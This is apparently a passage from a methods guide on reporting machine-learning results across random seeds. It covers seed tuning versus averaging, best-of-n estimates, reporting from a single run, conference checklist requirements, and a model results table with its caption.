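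In their simulations with 50 runs per method, the rule had about 5% false positives and 30% false negatives. Comparing one run of each method gave about 10% false positives and 75% false negatives, and comparing averages gave under 5% and about 90%. The last result is weak evidence against averages, because a difference counted only if it was at least about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. That threshold was bound to miss the smaller differences that the rule counts as meaningful. As Bouthillier and colleagues acknowledge, the threshold was the main problem, and a t-test would set it from the data.

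The 0.75 threshold is also less demanding than it looks, because only the upper end of the interval has to exceed it. A method that wins 20 of 29 pairs has a share of 69% and an interval of roughly 52% to 86%, so it passes. The rule is also unreliable with very few runs. If B wins all three pairs, resampling gives an interval from 100% to 100%, although B would win all three one time in eight even if the two methods were equally good.

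### The mean or the best run?

Researchers disagree about whether they may report results from their best seed. Bethard (2022), in *We need to talk about random seeds*, argues that a seed is a training setting like any other and should be tuned. Nobody objects when researchers try several learning rates and keep the best, and an average over untuned seeds includes models that no one would choose to use.

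Bethard accepts using several seeds to select a model, to combine models into an ensemble, or to measure how sensitive training is to the seed. He considers it risky to use a single fixed seed or to compare methods by varying only the seed. If the aim is to compare the best model each method can produce, most seeds yield models worse than that best one. If the aim is to compare the methods in general, all the settings should vary, and seeds alone cover only "a small biased slice". Of 85 language-processing papers he reviewed, 24 used a single fixed seed and 24 compared methods by seed alone.

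The argument leaves out a third aim, finding out what a reader would get by running a published recipe once with the published settings. Varying only the seed is right for that. Seeds also transfer less well than learning rates. A good learning rate often works on similar data, but Zhou and colleagues found no seed that was consistently best across tasks.

Seed tuning can only help if a run that does well on validation data (examples set aside for choosing between models) also does well on the test set. Bajgar, Kadlec and Kleindienst (2018), in *A Boo(n) for Evaluating Architecture Performance*, measured this by training an image classifier 74 times and a reading-comprehension model 370 times. When only chance varied between runs, the correlation between validation and test scores was 0.10 for one and 0.18 for the other. When the reading model's settings varied too, it was 0.83. For normally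 distributed scores:

expected test score of the best of n runs = mean + cₙ × correlation × standard deviation

The constant cₙ is 1.16 for five runs and 1.54 for ten. With a correlation of 0.1, keeping the best of five seeds gains about an eighth of a standard deviation, which is hardly worth the computing. This agrees with Jordan's finding that lucky CIFAR-10 runs were no better on other images. Keeping the best seed is probably worthwhile when some fine-tuning runs fail outright, because the validation score will usually reveal a failed run.

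If researchers choose the best run by its test score, the correlation is 1 and the reported score includes the whole gain, although part of that gain may be luck on the test items. On average, the best of five runs of method A on a task would then score 1.2 points above the method's mean on that task, and the best of 20 would score 1.9 points above it. In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard scanned up to 10,000 seeds on CIFAR-10 and reported that it was "surprisingly easy" to find outliers, although the variance was not very large.

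Trying more runs can raise the reported score even when the best run is selected honestly. In Bajgar and colleagues' random search over settings, the expected test accuracy of the selected model rose from 61.3% with one run to 63.3% with five and 63.5% with 20. They therefore suggest that researchers who want to report a best run should state a number of runs n, such as five, and use a larger set of m runs to estimate the expected test score of the best of n. The estimate is a weighted average of the m test scores. When the runs are ranked from worst to best on validation data, run j gets the weight (j/m)ⁿ − ((j − 1)/m)ⁿ. For the best of five estimated from ten runs, the top run gets 41% of the weight.

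| Reported figure | Claim it can support |
|---|---|
| Mean over seeds with fixed settings | What one run of this recipe gives on average |
| Mean over runs with varied seeds and settings | How the method performs across that range of settings |
| Expected best of n, chosen on validation data | What someone gets by training n models and keeping the best |
| Test score of one model chosen on validation data, with item-based error bars | How good that particular model is |
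| Highest test score among all runs | Only that one run reached this score |

If researchers choose settings because they did well with seeds 1 to 5, the mean over those seeds will also tend to be too high. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* finds that the best settings can depend strongly on the seeds used for tuning, and recommends using separate seeds for the final test.

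### When only one training run is affordable

A single run of a large model can still support a claim about that model. The error bar should come from variation across test items, and comparisons with another model should be paired on the same items, as Miller advises. The University of Edinburgh note warns that this error bar doesn't show whether the training method would work well again, so the claim must be limited to the trained model.

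Having only one run per task is less of a problem. If A and B each had one separate run on each of the four tasks, the planning formula would give a standard error of 1.75 points with the tasks treated as a sample, only slightly more than the 1.65 from three seeds. The usual calculation remains valid because the spread of the four leads already includes the seed noise. It fails if each method uses one model for all four tasks, because the same training noise then affects all four leads.

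Researchers can also repeat a part of the work that needs less compute, such as fine-tuning one pretrained model several times or training a smaller version with several seeds, and state which part they repeated. Neither fully replaces new runs at full size. In *PolyPythias*, the only two runs that went badly wrong were at the largest size, so a study of the smaller models would have missed the problem. Using a seed standard deviation from another paper is an even weaker substitute, since the training procedure can change it by a factor of 25.

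Bethard accepts a single seed when resources are extremely limited, as long as the paper acknowledges that the result may underestimate what the method could achieve. The paper should also acknowledge that the result may be an overestimate, because one run is about as likely to be lucky as unlucky. Bajgar and colleagues instead criticize researchers who have the resources for many runs but use them to find a better-looking score.

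### What conference checklists require

The main checklists require authors to disclose how they obtained their results, but they don't set a minimum number of seeds. NeurIPS expects error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support a paper's main claims. Authors should state the sources of variation, the type of error bar and their assumptions, such as normally distributed errors. NeurIPS rejects papers that omit the checklist.

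The 2026 form also recommends reporting a "2-sigma" error bar rather than claiming a 96% confidence interval when nobody has checked that the errors are normal. This is sensible with many runs. With only three runs, an interval of two standard errors on each side of the mean covers the true value only 82% of the time, even if the errors are normal, so authors should still give the number of runs.

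Recht (2025), in *Standard error of what now*, criticizes how these rules have grown. In 2023, authors were asked only whether they had reported error bars, for instance across random seeds. The 2024 version added the detailed instructions. Recht calls this "statistics creep", but agrees that it is good to check whether a result is stable. An instruction to name the source of variation takes only a few words to follow and resolves much of the ambiguity in an unlabelled ± figure, even if longer rules can encourage box-ticking.

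In its checklist for authors, the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL, 2024) asks whether they report descriptive statistics, such as error bars, and whether they make clear if a figure is a maximum, a mean or a single run. According to ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the completed checklist appears with each accepted paper starting with the 2025 EMNLP conference, and misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

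Other conferences cover details that these forms leave out. AAAI's 2023 *Reproducibility Checklist* includes the number of runs behind each result, a measure of variation and the method for setting seeds. For its 2026 conference, IJCAI asks for the number and range of values tried for each training setting and the criterion for choosing the final one. None of these items covers task weights or the order of averaging, so a paper can satisfy them all and still leave its macro-average unclear.

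### A model table and caption

For the running example, a complete report of the results fits in a small table:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Macro-average | Micro-average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test items | 8,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | | |
| Method A | 91 ± 1.0 | 71 ± 1.0 | 51 ± 1.0 | 31 ± 1.0 | 61.0 ± 0.5 | 84.6 ± 0.8 |
| Method B | 89 ± 1.0 | 74 ± 1.0 | 56 ± 1.0 | 36 ± 1.0 | 63.75 ± 0.5 | 83.8 ± 0.8 |
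| B − A | −2 | +3 | +5 | +5 | +2.75 [1.9, 3.6] | −0.8 [−2.2, 0.6] |

> The table shows the accuracy (%) of two methods on one backbone. Each method was fine-tuned separately on each of four tasks with each of three training seeds, giving 12 runs per method. Task scores are means over the three seeds. The macro-average weights the four task scores equally, and the micro-average weights them by number of items (80%, 10%, 8% and 2%). The ± figures are sample standard deviations across training seeds, not standard errors. They are for a single run in the task columns and for an average over one run per task in the last two columns, assuming independent runs. Square brackets show 95% t intervals (16 degrees of freedom) for B's lead with new training seeds on the same tasks and items, assuming normal errors with equal variance. If the tasks are a sample from a wider population, the interval for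 the macro-averaged lead is −2.5 to 8.0.

A real paper would also report how the models generated their answers, the number of decoding seeds if the answers were sampled, and how the researchers chose the training settings. An appendix with all 24 individual scores would let readers recalculate every figure in the table and apply their own task weights.
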